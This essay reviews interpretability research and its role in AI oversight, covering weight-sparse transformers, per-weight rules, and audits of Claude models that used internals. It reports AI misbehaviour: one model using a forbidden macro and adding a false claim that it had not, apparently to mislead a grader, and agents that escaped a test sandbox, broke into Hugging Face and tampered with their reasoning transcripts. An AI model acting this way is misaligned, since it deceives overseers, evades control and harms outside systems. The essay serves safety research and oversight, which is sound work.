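Developers could train a model with fewer parts to read, instead of summarising a complicated one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, software removed every part the model did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

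The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention component locates the mark and copies its type, so the model produces the matching one. A person can't hold 12 nodes in mind at once, but the explanation has only two steps.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A longer list would dilute the average, so the model should close a nested list with too few brackets once the list was long enough. It made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of larger models have led to such a specific prediction about unseen inputs.

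Understanding each circuit took roughly a researcher-day, even though Gao and colleagues had chosen three tasks that looked simple. Some parts also connected to much more of the model than the diagrams show. The nodes in the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and related parts that the researchers left out had another 1,217.

The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. They also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A sparse model might be used to explain only how a larger model handles deception or refusal,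 which would take less computation than explaining everything. The researchers acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of such a model an AI system could describe one weight at a time:

1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most.
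2. A language model wrote short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking".
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%.
4. They tested the best rule on ten new samples of text.

By the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, 1.5% for an ordinary model of the same design, and 0.4% for another ordinary model. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so somebody would still have to work out how thousands of them fit together.

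### What auditors have used in practice

Developers publish system cards about the abilities and risks of new models, and some of the audits behind these cards now use the models' internals. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and rigged its code-execution tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

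An example from the Claude Mythos Preview audit was more worrying. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although the model never wrote about a grader or about misleading one.

Auditors can also change a model's internals to make a test more realistic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's research, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. Anthropic weakened the model's internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether it then behaved worse. Anthropic ran nine alignment evaluations on Opus 4.6 in a similar way. In six, the model showed almost no sign of test awareness even before the change, and in the other three the signs faded as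 the researchers strengthened the intervention.

These audits used internals to investigate a few suspicious cases or to answer one question about many tests. Nobody read the whole model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and discusses the limits of each.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators had almost nothing but text to work from. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how staff from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. One person working eight hours a day would have had about two minutes per transcript.

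The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering, and it could not question the main model involved. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in the published reports. OpenAI said that the monitor it normally uses for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running, a problem that a better way to read activations would not have fixed.

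### How much should oversight depend on internals?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. He hoped to develop something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power before its release. The essay described a race in which AI might become extremely powerful before anyone could interpret it.

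About ten days later, Nanda replied indirectly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that neither internals nor outputs are likely to give high confidence that a very capable model is honest. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. Nanda still considered the tools worth using alongside other safeguards. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents over long chains of thought.

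Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring and finding the causes of misbehaviour, though it still does basic science. But Lindsey also thinks reading internals has become more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

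The two teams therefore agree more than the essays of 2025 suggest. Both have moved towards narrower tools, and neither says these tools can certify a model as safe. Barez and colleagues are also unsure whether current methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

Combining safeguards helps only if they fail in different situations. Three checks that each miss 20% of problems will all miss only 0.8% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same problems. An AI reviewer and an auditing agent that both read a model's written reasoning could easily miss the same problem when the model leaves it out. A probe reads the model's internal activations instead, so it might still detect the problem, but only if someone had already thought to look for it.
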